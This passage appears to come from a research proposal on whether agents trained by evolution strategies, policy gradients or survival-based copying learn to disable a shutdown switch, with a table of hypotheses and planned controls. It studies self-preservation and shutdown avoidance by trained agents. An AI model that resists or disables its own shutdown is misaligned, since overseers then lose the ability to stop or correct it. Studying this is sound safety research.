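|---|---|---|
| Drives come from selection for persistence | No useless self-protection under any method | It spreads under all three methods |
| Drives come from instrumental convergence | Self-protection where it earns points, under all three methods, and perhaps a habit that carries over to other cases | The same, plus any useless self-protection that copying adds |
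| ES is finite differences | ES matches a policy gradient method with suitable noise added to the weights | The same |
| ES optimises an average over nearby networks | ES may differ from policy gradients at large σ, towards whichever habit tolerates noise better | The same |
| Selection itself climbs a gradient | The name of the method makes no difference | The same effect as adding points for survival to the score |
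| ES lacks what makes selection Darwinian | ES resembles policy gradients more than it resembles a process that selects for survival | Useless self-protection can spread under ES too, because copying whole networks creates lineages |

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. The new map would also test this prediction. If those assumptions hold here, agents in all six groups should tend to disable the new switch. If only agents from the groups where copying depended on survival did so, that would suggest the drive comes from selection for persistence.

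If ES and policy gradients gave different results under random copying, the researcher would need to check whether noise or smoothing explained the difference before attributing it to evolution. They could do this by adding noise to the policy gradient updates or varying σ. Under survival-based copying, a difference could also arise because selection needs variation. The random walk in ES would make the 20 networks drift apart faster than under policy gradients, so useful differences in survival might appear sooner. The researcher could test this by adding the same amount of drift to the policy gradient networks.

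Copying must also happen often enough to affect behaviour. Each update on delivery points trains the networks to leave the switch alone when shutdown comes after delivery, while survival-based copying favours those that disable it. If copying were too rare, the updates would erase its effect and all six groups could look alike. A pilot run should therefore shorten the interval between rounds of copying until copying clearly changes behaviour under at least one method. The main experiment should then use that interval for all three methods.
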